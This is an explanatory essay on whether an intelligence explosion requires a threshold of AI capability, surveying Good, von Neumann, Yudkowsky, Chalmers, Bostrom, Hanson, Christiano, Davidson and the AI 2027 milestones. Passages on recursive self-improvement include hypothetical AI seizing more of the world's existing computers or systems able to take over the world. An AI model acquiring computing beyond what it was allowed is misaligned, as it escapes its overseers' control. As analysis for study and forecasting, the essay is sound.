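# Whether an intelligence explosion requires a threshold of AI capability, and why the date of that threshold is hard to forecast

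## The intelligence explosion hypothesis and three meanings of threshold

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems doing AI research compress years of progress in AI into months or less. Building AI is intellectual work, and the hypothesis is that an AI system good enough at that work could help build a better one, which could help even more. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed versions of this idea since the late 1940s. It is now a practical matter for AI companies, whose own systems write most of their code. Researchers disagree about what an explosion would require. Many think AI must first reach a threshold, but they use that word for at least three different things.

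### Good's argument

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the hypothesis in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, that human intelligence would fall far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

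One better machine is only an improvement, so Good's conclusion depends on the unstated premise that the design step repeats. Ord (2026) makes this premise explicit in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. A first system has to create a second, and the second a third, with each more able than the last at intellectual work, including AI research. Good's definition does not settle how large each improvement would be or how long it would take, so Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that his explosion may not follow. The improvements could peter out if new ideas get harder to find as research advances, or if the work has to wait for something AI cannot supply, such as computing power.

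Although people sometimes read more into it, Good's argument shows at most that ultraintelligence is sufficient for an intelligence explosion, meaning that it would guarantee one. He did not argue that ultraintelligence is necessary, and his premises give no reason to think an explosion could not occur without it. The argument uses only one of the activities in his definition, machine design, so a machine that excelled at designing machines but could not argue a court case would serve just as well.

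The machine also may not have to be better than people even at design, because having many copies might make up for not being better. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that if AI matched expert AI researchers at about the running cost of today's systems, one leading developer's existing computers could do the work of at least millions of top human researchers. The leading companies currently employ thousands of researchers.

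Good had set a lower threshold in earlier work. In 1959, according to the timeline of early writings in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), he asked only for a machine "good enough" to design a better one, without specifying how intelligent that machine would have to be. Three years later, Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described a more concrete threshold, well below a machine that far surpasses everybody at everything. He imagined engineers starting with a machine whose potential intelligence was only that of a small lizard. A far more expensive machine would match a human baby, and spending slightly more again would produce "the baby Newton and better". People would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and much cheaper one. He thought science would then develop explosively, and guessed that this would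 happen in 1978.

The 1962 essay also contains early doubts about sufficiency. Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it probably had none. In a note at the end, an editor warned that even a very good artificial intelligence might not solve some scientific problems for a very long time.

In 1949 lectures quoted by lukeprog, the mathematician John von Neumann claimed that automata that build other automata must pass a threshold before the process can become explosive. Below a critical size, he said, they can produce only simpler offspring, so the process degenerates. Above it, they can produce offspring more complex than themselves, and the process can become explosive. This is a threshold in the full sense because it separates failure from possible explosion, whereas Good's argument describes only what happens above it.

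### Terms, and two definitions of an explosion

The repeated process that Ord describes is called recursive self-improvement. AI helps to make better AI, which then helps more, with or without humans taking part. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that some writers apply the term to any feedback from AI to AI development, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for improvement that needs no people. *When AI builds itself*, by the AI company Anthropic, leans towards the last sense, using "full recursive self-improvement" for systems that can build their own successors entirely. The broad sense is safer for discussing thresholds, because reserving the term for full autonomy already puts a threshold into the definition.

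Human-level AI is AI that can do the intellectual work people do about as well as they do. Present systems are hard to place above or below a single line because their abilities are uneven. Chan and colleagues note that these systems sometimes beat human experts at research problems, while OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans in virtually all intellectual work, which is close to what Good meant by ultraintelligence. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and writers describe it as fast or slow, or in older terms "hard" or "soft". *Intelligence explosion*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, distinguishes hard from soft takeoff only by speed.

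"Intelligence explosion" has a loose definition and a strict one. The loose definition is the compression of years of advances into months or less. Chan and colleagues use it, and it applies below unless a work requires the other. Good's definition was even looser. In a 1962 footnote, he used "explosive" to mean far faster than had ever happened in any science. Cunningham and colleagues use the strict definition, in which AI capabilities become infinite in a finite time. A mathematical curve can have this property, but Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects it of AI. A model with such a curve can still describe the steep part of the rise well, before some limit that the model omits slows it.

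The choice of definition affects which thresholds could be necessary. If replacing human researchers with AI made progress ten times as fast, and progress then stayed at that speed, what used to take a year would take about five weeks. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) counts such a case as an explosion even though progress is no longer accelerating, but it would not count under the strict definition.

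Conversely, self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without more human researchers or computing power, might begin so gradually that nobody would call it an explosion for years. Cunningham and colleagues stress that it need not last.

### Three loops through which AI can improve AI

Good wrote of machines designing machines, a process that Davidson and colleagues divide into three feedback loops, which run at very different speeds. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, the training data and the techniques for getting more out of a finished model. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research now done by engineers at firms such as NVIDIA (which designs chips), TSMC (which makes them) and ASML (which builds the machines that print them). Better chips run better AI, which does more chip research. In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials,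 build the factories and run them, so the number of chips grows as well as their quality.

| Loop | Main delay in one trip round | Chance that the loop alone would sustain acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new leading model; much less to enhance a finished one | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Many months to fit new technology into factories and print a stock of chips | About 65% |
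| Chip production | Years to build new factories | About 80% |

Davidson and colleagues estimated these chances by judgement in March 2025. They assumed that AI had fully automated the loop in question, and they set aside human obstacles such as regulation or war.

Generation time is Ord's term for how long one trip round the loop takes, from an improvement in AI to its use in building the next system. Software has the shortest generation time because nobody has to manufacture anything, so a developer can put a better model to work on research almost as soon as it exists. A better chip design can go into production within weeks, but replacing the chips already in use takes far longer. Davidson and colleagues estimate that factories would need about a year to make as many chips as already existed, based on NVIDIA's revenue from AI chips, which had been doubling roughly every twelve months.

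They also expect AI to take over software research first. That research is entirely virtual, and AI companies can generate the training data and observe their own workflows directly. Much of the knowledge behind chips passes from master to apprentice inside other companies, and testing a new chip idea often requires a physical experiment. Chip production also needs advanced robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI to advance.

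In the table, the faster loops are the weaker ones. The software loop could bring the most sudden explosion, but Davidson and colleagues give it only even odds of sustaining acceleration on its own. If it proved too weak, an explosion might still come later and more gradually, once the chip loops were also running. The loops add to one another, since better or more numerous chips allow further software improvements. Reaching the threshold for one loop does not necessarily mean reaching it for the others, because AI could be running software research on its own years before any robot could build a chip factory.

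### What "threshold" can mean

An ability threshold is a level of skill that an AI system must reach before an intelligence explosion can start. Good's ultraintelligent machine and his baby Newton are both candidates for that level. Ability is a property of the system itself, so an examiner could in principle test whether a system has reached the threshold by giving it tasks.

An automation threshold is a share of AI research work that AI must be able to do. Whether AI reaches it depends on cost as well as skill. A system that matched a good researcher but cost a hundred times as much to run would replace few researchers. Cunningham and colleagues therefore include cost in their definition of "R&D automatability", the point at which AI can, on its own, make technical improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at equal cost. They distinguish this from actual automation because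 companies might keep employing people after that point, either because they adopt AI slowly or because regulators require it. The share also depends on which work is counted. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026, but in August it completed only 26% of the company's research and development work with no more than high-level human supervision.

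A feedback threshold is the point at which gains in AI increase later research output by more than the growing difficulty of research reduces it. No test of a single AI system could locate this threshold, because it depends on the whole research process: how much each better model speeds up the work, how quickly the easy ideas run out, and how much the work has to wait for people, data or computing power. In the simplest model that Cunningham and colleagues present, research passes the threshold when a one per cent improvement in algorithms raises the rate of further improvement by more than one per cent. Acceleration then sustains itself for as long as that condition holds.

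A hypothetical laboratory shows how AI can cross one of these three thresholds without crossing another. The laboratory has a fixed number of staff and computers. Its first improvement to its AI takes 100 hours of work, with 30 spent writing code and 70 spent choosing, running and interpreting experiments. Because researchers use the easiest ideas first, each further improvement of the same size would take people 20% more work than the one before.

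The AI now begins to write 80% of the code in negligible time. The second improvement would have taken people 120 hours, 36 of them on code. The AI saves about 29, so the job takes 91 hours, and progress speeds up. The next model writes all the code. The third improvement would have taken people 144 hours, and the AI saves 43, which leaves 101. The fourth takes 121. Progress speeds up once and then slows, even though the AI does all the coding. Each new model would have to remove a sixth of the hours still left to people to hold the pace steady, and more than a sixth to keep it rising. By the third improvement, the laboratory has automated all of its coding but only 30% of its research, so it is still below the feedback threshold.

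The evidence so far suggests that real laboratories may be in a similar position. Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with an index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one score. They calculated that acceleration would sustain itself if each one-point gain raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimated the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on what companies had reported about their engineers' productivity. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and add that the figure has been rising. The calculation is weak evidence of how far off the feedback threshold is, but it does show that the share of code written by AI is a poor guide to that distance.

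The next two questions are which of these thresholds, if any, AI must cross before an explosion can begin, and whether anyone can know the date of that crossing beforehand. The second question depends partly on the first, because correctly predicting the year in which AI would write four fifths of a laboratory's code would not amount to predicting an explosion.

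## The case for a single decisive threshold

The simplest answer is that a single threshold determines whether an intelligence explosion occurs. Until AI reaches it, AI's contributions to its own improvement die out, and progress depends on people. After that, each improvement leads to more than one further improvement, so the process sustains itself. If this is right, forecasters need to predict only one date. The idea is older than Good's argument, and its supporters have described the threshold in terms of complexity, chain reactions, intelligence and shares of work.

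### Von Neumann's critical size

Von Neumann arrived at his threshold by trying to reconcile two observations. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another must contain a full description of it and rules for assembling it, so complexity seems bound to fall from one generation of machines to the next. Yet living things descend from far simpler organisms. In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), which Arthur Burks edited from the 1949 lectures and a later manuscript, von Neumann concluded that complexity must fall only below a critical size, above which it can increase.

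He supported this with a design on paper. About a dozen kinds of simple part, such as girders, switches and muscles, float in unlimited numbers in a container. Machine A reads a coded description of any object and builds the object from the parts. Machine B copies descriptions. A controller, C, makes B copy the description that the assembly carries, makes A build from one copy, and attaches the other copy to the product. If the description is of A, B and C, the product is a complete duplicate that can repeat the process. If the description also includes another machine, D, the offspring has a component that its parent lacked.

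The design shows that a machine can make something more complicated than itself, but not how large such a machine must be. Von Neumann guessed that the minimum was in the millions of parts, though the number depends on what counts as a part. He admitted that the whole claim would stay vague until somebody defined complexity properly. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* later gave one formal version. It ranks each system by its capacity to generate others, and proves that this rank usually falls from parent to offspring, but that a threshold rank exists.

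This is a threshold for construction, though, and it doesn't require intelligence. Machine A follows its description without understanding it, and anything new has to come from whoever wrote the description or from a chance error in it. According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of notes hosted by Indiana University, von Neumann was looking for the minimum complexity needed for evolution and wasn't interested in mere copying, since crystals can do that. A system above his threshold could still take as long as evolution did to produce anything clever. An AI that designs its successor on purpose would have to pass a different threshold, and von Neumann's result is only a precedent for thinking that one exists.

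### Seed AI and the nuclear pile

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky moved the threshold from construction to design. He coined the term "seed AI". *Seed AI*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, defines it as a general AI that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human help. Such an AI might start with very little intelligence and reach or pass the human level after many rounds. The decisive capability is improving its own code, and its builders need only get the starting conditions right.

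*Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008), written during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, compares the moment when that process becomes self-sustaining to the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team produced in Chicago on 2 December 1942. The team had built a pile of uranium and graphite in layers. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and the multiplication factor, k, is the average number of these that split another atom. A chain of splits dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. With the 57th in place, he pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod a little at a time. After each pull the radiation rose and levelled off, until the last pull brought k to 1.0006 and the radiation kept rising, doubling every two minutes.

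Yudkowsky's point was that the small difference between 0.9994 and 1.0006 has large effects. Nobody could detect it in a single generation of neutrons. Over 1,000 generations, 1,000 neutrons would become about 550 at the lower value and about 1,820 at the higher. Over 10,000 generations, they would become two or three at the lower value and about 400,000 at the higher. The 57th layer of bricks was no different from the 56th, so someone looking only at the bricks would have had no reason to expect a different result.

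The pile also weakens the case for a *single* threshold, because it has one critical point at which the reaction sustains itself and another at which it becomes too fast to control. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, explains that about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late, from the decay of fission products. Without them, k was only 0.9946, so the reaction could not grow until they arrived. If k had been 1.0006 for the prompt neutrons alone, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second. For AI, the equivalent of prompt neutrons would be improvements that a system can use at once, by rewriting its software or taking over more of the world's existing computers. The equivalent of late neutrons would be improvements that require new chip factories.

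Yudkowsky describes three outcomes. If k is below 1, the result is a "fizzle", in which little is left for even very capable machines to improve. If k is slightly above 1, the result is "combustion", in which the whole economy gradually speeds up. An explosion happens only when prompt k is well above 1. By his account, crossing the first critical point could therefore bring a change that takes decades.

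He called the comparison inexact in 2008, and in 2013 he added that he did not intend it as an argument by analogy. One difference is that the bricks and rods set a pile's k, and extra neutrons don't change it, whereas a self-improving AI would change its own k. Each improvement might make the next one easier, or might use up the easiest one available. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* points out that a programmer cannot apply the same improvement to the same code twice, so somebody has to invent a new one each time. An AI's k could rise above 1 and later fall back. The feedback threshold in Cunningham and colleagues' simplest model is a more recent concept, similar to k, that allows for this.

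Readers of the 2008 post also objected that Fermi could name the layer in advance because he had a precise, tested theory of neutrons, while Yudkowsky had nothing comparable for intelligence. Yudkowsky later agreed. He wrote that people should not use present knowledge to make Fermi-style predictions about the moment of criticality, and he gave the date of an intelligence explosion as an example of something people probably cannot know.

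He was much more confident that the threshold would be sharp. According to a summary of his post *Recursive Self-Improvement* (1 December 2008), anyone who takes a process that is good at improving other processes and turns it on itself should "either see it flatline, or FOOM" ("foom" is slang for a sudden explosion). Steady progress at a human pace would require returns to stay very close to the balance point between the two, which he thought extremely unlikely. The prediction remains untested, because nobody has yet turned such a process fully on itself. AI companies' systems now do a good deal of the work of building new systems, and progress has neither stopped nor exploded, but this is not a counterexample because people still direct most of that work.

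### Chalmers's premises

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers restated Good's argument as a chain of premises. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
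3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++, unless something such as a disaster or a decision to stop prevents it.

Prinz (2013), who thinks the reasoning is faulty, summarises the support for premise 1 as the claim that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to emulate it, meaning to reproduce its workings in a computer. Premise 2 depends on the idea of an extendible method, which Chalmers defines as "a method that can easily be improved, yielding more intelligent systems" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012). If people build AI by such a method, they can improve the method and get AI+. Writing software is a plausible example, because all known software seems improvable, according to the Alignment Forum entry *Extensibility argument for greater-than-human intelligence*. Having children is not an extendible method, because parents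 who get better at it do not have cleverer babies.

Emulating a brain is not extendible either, as Chalmers acknowledged in a talk reported in The New Atlantis, a magazine about technology and society. A perfect emulation is only as intelligent as the original brain. This leaves a gap between the first two premises, because the route that best assures us AI is possible does not lead to AI+. For the argument to work, people must find another route, and Chalmers thought simulated evolution was the most plausible.

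In Premise 3, machines take over the design work. Yudkowsky quotes the assumption behind it, which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis: within some class of systems, a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. Suppose people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves. Under the thesis, being 10% more intelligent than its designers lets that machine design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. After 25 such steps, the machines are nearly eleven times as intelligent as the first. If each step instead brings half the percentage gain of the step before (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), no machine ever becomes more than about 21% more intelligent than the people who built the first one. Both sequences begin with AI+, but they differ in the return on each design step, which the definition of AI+ does not specify.

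Human-level AI also plays a smaller part in the premises than it first appears to. In premise 2, people extend the method, and the AI need not contribute. According to The New Atlantis, Chalmers said in the same talk that the starting intelligence need not be very smart, as long as it can create something smarter than itself. That ability is a threshold in the argument's sense, but it is not defined by a level of intelligence. People have already passed it if they can build AI+.

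### Bostrom's crossover

The philosopher Nick Bostrom tied the threshold to the source of the work. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he expressed the speed of improvement as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort going into a system. Recalcitrance is how much effort a given improvement to the system takes. The crossover is the point beyond which the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. Bostrom argued that after the crossover, any gain in ability proportionally increases the effort going into the next gain, so intelligence grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant. Salamon (2011), of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had earlier placed the start of the feedback at a similar point, where an AI becomes better at AI design than the team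 of programmers who built it.

In a simple example, people put in 100 units of effort a month to improve an AI, and the AI adds as many units as its score on some scale of ability. Raising the score by one point takes 10 units. At a score of 20, the combined 120 units raise the score by 12 points a month. At 99 the gain is 19.9 points a month, and at 101 it is 20.1. The crossover, where the AI contributes as much as people do, is at a score of 100, but progress speeds up well before that and does not jump there.

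If improvement gets harder, so that each point takes as many units as the current score, progress slows from 6 points a month at a score of 20 to 2 at the crossover and 1.25 at 400, even though the AI is by then doing four fifths of the work. The crossover is an automation threshold, set at half of all the work, but in Bostrom's formula acceleration depends just as much on recalcitrance. He thought there were reasons to expect recalcitrance to be low at about the human level, but that is a separate claim about how hard research is, and the definition of the crossover does not support it.

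### Why the threshold should lie at human ability

A process in software need not change when it reaches human ability just because that level is a natural landmark for people. One argument for treating human ability as the threshold is that people are the only known builders of AI, so a machine that equals them at AI research could at least continue their work. Human ability therefore seems sufficient, though a lower level might be too.

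Yudkowsky tried to find lower and upper limits for the threshold. Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight or understanding, though on a naive estimate this took between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ organisms. A system with slightly more insight might need far fewer attempts, and unlike evolution, it could immediately use each improvement to look for the next. For the upper limit, he imagined a machine as able as John von Neumann that worked faster and on more problems at once than any human team. He argued that if this machine could not build something better than itself, people could not either. His best guess was that an explosion would start well below this upper limit and well above an improved version of the self-optimising software of his day. By his own account, he based this guess mostly on ignorance. The whole range falls short of Good's ultraintelligence.

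In this picture the threshold depends on both how intelligent a system is and how much it searches, so a less intelligent system could cross it by searching more than a more intelligent one would need to. Developers might therefore cross it with any of many combinations of the two. Yudkowsky reasoned that they had advanced toward the threshold many times without an explosion, so any one new advance was unlikely to start one, although some later advance might well do so.

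He also described when a threshold near human ability would make sense. Mice would do no better than chance at modifying mice. If AI research is like that, a system less able than a competent computer scientist contributes almost nothing to its own improvement, and people have to do the work until it reaches that level. The Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* gives a reason to think so. Improving a large program usually means rethinking what it should do, which requires the full range of mental abilities. The essay calls many stories of overnight takeoff circular because they assume a superhuman programmer at the start. Today's systems have since shown that some of these abilities can, to some extent, develop without the others, as they are much better at coding than at running research.

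In *Self-improving AI* (2007), the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall put the threshold at human ability but doubted that one machine was enough. He looked for a level of "universality", at which a learning program can improve itself without limit. No program had reached it in half a century of attempts. The most promising, Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, worked well at first and then stalled. Hall found only one clear example of universality, the scientific community. An individual scientist can get stuck in a mistaken way of thinking for life, but a community contains people who think differently, and sooner or later one of them has an approach that fits the problem. He suspected that the average person falls just short of universality. Unlimited feedback could therefore begin only after human-level AIs had improved enough to match research scientists, and only if there were a community of them.

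The need for many machines matters less than it did in 2007, when Hall believed that only the ten or so largest supercomputers could run a human-level AI. If Chan and colleagues are right, a developer that had one expert AI researcher would have a very large community of them at once. But Hall's argument depends on the community's members having different biases, and a million copies of one model may share the same blind spots. It is not known whether developers could create enough variety by giving the copies different instructions or training. Hall's forecast that the first human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers now looks wrong, since programming is among the things AI does best.

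A separate objection is that a lone AI would be competing with everybody else who is improving AI. Yudkowsky tentatively attributes to Hanson the view that one machine is insignificant beside an economy of seven billion people, so most of its progress would come from outside. *How Quickly Will Machine Intelligence Take Off?*, an online essay, reports a related argument that Hall made in 2008, that a machine that has to earn its living could spend only a small part of its resources on improving itself. Yudkowsky answered that a lead can grow if discoveries do not spread, as when a project keeps its methods secret. The threshold therefore depends on the competition, since a machine that could outdo a small isolated team might make no noticeable difference to a world that shares its results.

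### Chimpanzees and humans

The best-known evidence for a sharp threshold comes from biology. Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor about five million years ago and remain genetically very similar, yet humans have spread across the planet and developed science. Hall found it hard to avoid the conclusion that human ancestors had crossed "some mental watershed". He also cited evidence that Neanderthal technology hardly changed for 100,000 years, although Neanderthals had brains about 10% larger than those of modern humans. If a modest change in brains made such a difference, a modest change in an AI might do the same.

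In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky suggested that one improvement had opened the way to another, so that selection working at a steady rate could have produced an abrupt rise in ability. Modelling other minds might have helped with modelling one's own, which helped with language, which made it more useful to outwit rivals. He presented the details as a guess, and pointed out that this is a single case and that evolution is nothing like a human engineer.

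Hall's own paper shows that the comparison can also support the opposite conclusion. Chimpanzees learn a great deal, but they will never create even a chimpanzee-level AI. Every other known animal also has a ceiling, and humans may just have a higher one. No known animal has redesigned its own brain, so biology cannot show that an AI that passed the human level would keep improving.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects a gradual takeoff, challenged the inference that the threshold is sharp in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing as chimpanzees, not for science, technology or the accumulation of culture. Humans are better than chimpanzees at those selected tasks too, but by a much smaller margin than at science. He argued that it is therefore unsurprising that a few simple changes could make a similar animal far better at science.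 AI developers choose what to improve. If they work directly on research ability, they should find the simple changes early, while the systems are still weak, and ability should rise in smaller steps.

The reply weakens the comparison considerably, but only for abilities that developers work on. Companies now train and test their models on programming and other research tasks, so by Christiano's reasoning a sudden leap in those skills would be surprising. A leap would be less surprising in an ability that is hard to score, such as judging which research question is worth a year's work. If the last missing ability is of this kind, it could still improve suddenly, as human abilities did relative to those of chimpanzees, with little warning from developers' tests.

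Timing also weakens the comparison. Anatomically modern humans lived as foragers for most of their roughly 300,000 years, and the fast growth in their capabilities came after farming, writing and specialised work, without any comparable change in the brain. Crossing whatever mental threshold separates humans from chimpanzees therefore did not determine when that growth would happen.

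## The case for several thresholds or a gradual slope

In another account, progress speeds up without any one mind crossing a decisive threshold. The growth that came with farming, writing and specialised work fits this account. Hanson defended it against Yudkowsky in blog posts in 2008, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Later gradual accounts deal more directly with AI research. Some describe a smooth slope, while others describe several thresholds months or years apart.

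### Many small innovations

Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to take over most industries. He accepted that tools help make other tools, and that a set of them occasionally improves together very quickly. But these bursts usually run out, and he counted no more than three in human history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

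Hanson thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart came closest to trying the plan. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools, then led a skilled team that worked on them for years. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and its tools never seemed to make it radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Hanson doubted that a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because most tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few big ones. The small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

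Hanson had made a similar point about AI ten years earlier, which Yudkowsky (1998) quoted in *Re*, a reply on a mailing list. Hanson argued that if half a dozen big insights accounted for most progress in AI, somebody could write them all on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. He thought this was far from true.

If progress consists of small insights, no developer is likely to get far ahead by having one that the others lack. Hanson wrote that the best competitor's lead tends to be large when quality depends on a few big design choices, and small when competitors can learn from one another's work. He thought farming and industry had given their winners smaller leads than some earlier innovations had, mainly because information had begun to leak more easily. On this view, growth speeds up across the whole economy, and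 no single system passes a decisive point. The change could still be very fast. Yudkowsky took Hanson to be predicting that the economy would double every month after the next great innovation.

Yudkowsky replied that the past was a poor guide because the process doing the improving had hardly changed. Natural selection was not redesigned by the cats it produced, and scientific discoveries have barely changed scientists' brains. An AI that rewrote itself would be improving the very thing that makes the improvements, and he thought this difference explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Hanson answered that the theory does not fit history well enough. It implies that the arrival of human culture raised growth far more than farming or industry did, but the three increases seem to have been similar in size.

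Engelbart's failure is good evidence against expecting a small group with better tools to take over, but it is weaker evidence about today's AI companies. Engelbart's team was tiny and its tools could not do its research, whereas Chan and colleagues estimate that one company could run millions of AI researchers. Such a company might produce the thousands of small insights internally. Hanson's argument would still apply if many of those insights come only from customers using the tools for their own work.

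### Mediocre before excellent

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano argued, without relying on economic history, that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is excellent at it. Developers would use the mediocre version because it would already be useful, so research would speed up somewhat before the excellent version existed. He applied the same reasoning to AI's effect on the world. If a developer can raise a certain sum to train a system that could take over the world, then six months earlier somebody could profitably have spent half as much on one that would merely transform it.

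He also answered those who, like Hall, look for a level of universality at which a system can go on learning without limit. If universality is so valuable, he argued, designers will accept higher costs and lower speeds to get it, so it should appear early, in systems that are still weak. Yudkowsky called this very plausible in a line-by-line response, published with a conversation between the two (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). But he objected that the weak system might not stay weak for long once its developers gave it a hundred times as much computing power.

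Christiano defined a slow takeoff by world output so that the disagreement could be tested. In a slow takeoff, output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas at 3% a year it takes about 23 years. Bostrom, as quoted by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, defines a slow takeoff as one that lasts decades or centuries and a moderate takeoff as one that lasts months or years. Christiano's slow takeoff could easily be moderate by Bostrom's definitions.

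Christiano's test can classify a takeoff as fast even when AI crosses no threshold. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a case in which AI is a perfect substitute for people, so world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. Suppose human output stays constant at 1. The first one-year doubling begins when AI output also reaches 1, because total output then rises from 2 to 4. Four years earlier, AI output was only 1/81, so total output rose from 1.01 to 2 over those four years, just short of doubling. The test therefore classifies the takeoff as fast, although AI output grew at a constant rate. If human output also grew by 3% a year, the same growth in AI output would count as a slow takeoff.

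Regulation could also distort the result. Yudkowsky pointed out that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and that most of the delay comes afterwards, from bureaucracy. Better AI would not necessarily shorten that delay, so world output could stay on its usual trend while AI became much more capable. The test is useful for estimating how much warning we will get from the economy, but it cannot show whether AI research has a threshold.

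### From a fifth of tasks to all of them

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, replaced the single threshold with an interval. It begins when AI could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when AI could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations could make the necessary changes profitably and within a year. There must also be enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who does those tasks.

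The model works like a calculation of travel time, with the interval roughly equal to distance divided by speed. Distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train the AI at the end than the AI at the beginning. Effective compute combines the amount of computing with the quality of the algorithms:

effective compute = software quality × computing per dollar × dollars spent

If algorithms become twice as efficient, effective compute doubles even if the developer buys no more chips. Davidson's best guess for the distance was a factor of 10,000 in effective compute, though he thought anything from 10 to 100 million was plausible.

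He estimated the speed in stages. With human investment alone, effective compute in the largest training run would roughly triple each year, and crossing the distance would take about eight years. A more careful treatment of investment and its bottlenecks raised this to twelve. He then let AI take over a growing share of the research on software and chips as it improved, which cut the estimate to five. When he ran the model many times, varying the uncertain inputs, the median was 2.9 years. A tenth of the runs took less than 0.8 years and a tenth more than 12.5, counting only those that reached full automation by 2100.

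For tasks in software and hardware research alone, the median interval was longer, at 4.3 years, because AI might automate research earlier than other work, so the interval can start sooner. Davidson used his judgement to adjust the results for factors missing from the model, such as sudden jumps in ability and delays in deploying AI. His best guesses were three years for the general economy and five for research.

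The length of the interval depends heavily on how hard it is to build AI that can do every cognitive task. If it is easy, the capability gap is small, and developers will still be using only a small share of the world's chips at the start of the interval. They could then close much of the gap by buying or renting more chips. In this model, if full automation arrives early, takeoff therefore also tends to be fast. Davidson also expected the step from full automation to superintelligence to take less than a year, because AI would by then have increased the effort going into software research more than tenfold, and software efficiency was already doubling about once a year.

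Nothing special happens at 20%, which Davidson called a fairly arbitrary starting point. Reaching 5% might reflect a single success such as automated driving, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the world. Starting at 25% would shorten the reported interval without changing the process. The model shows that partial automation can speed up progress a great deal without any decisive threshold. It is not evidence that no such threshold exists, because Davidson assumed that AI capabilities improve continuously with research effort.

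### The AI 2027 milestones

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, divides the rise into named milestones. It introduced them in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress becomes extremely fast, and revised them that December. The table compares the definitions in AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* with those in the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The "project" in the later definitions is a company's effort to build human-level AI.

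| Milestone | April 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder, later automated coder | Does the best human coder's job in AI research, but faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies | Replaces the project's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Does the best human AI researcher's job, but faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies | Fully automates AI research and matches the top human researcher's judgement |
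| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceeds a superhuman AI researcher by twice the gap between that system and an automated median company researcher | Exceeds the project's top human researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | No equivalent | Is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task | Exceeds the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

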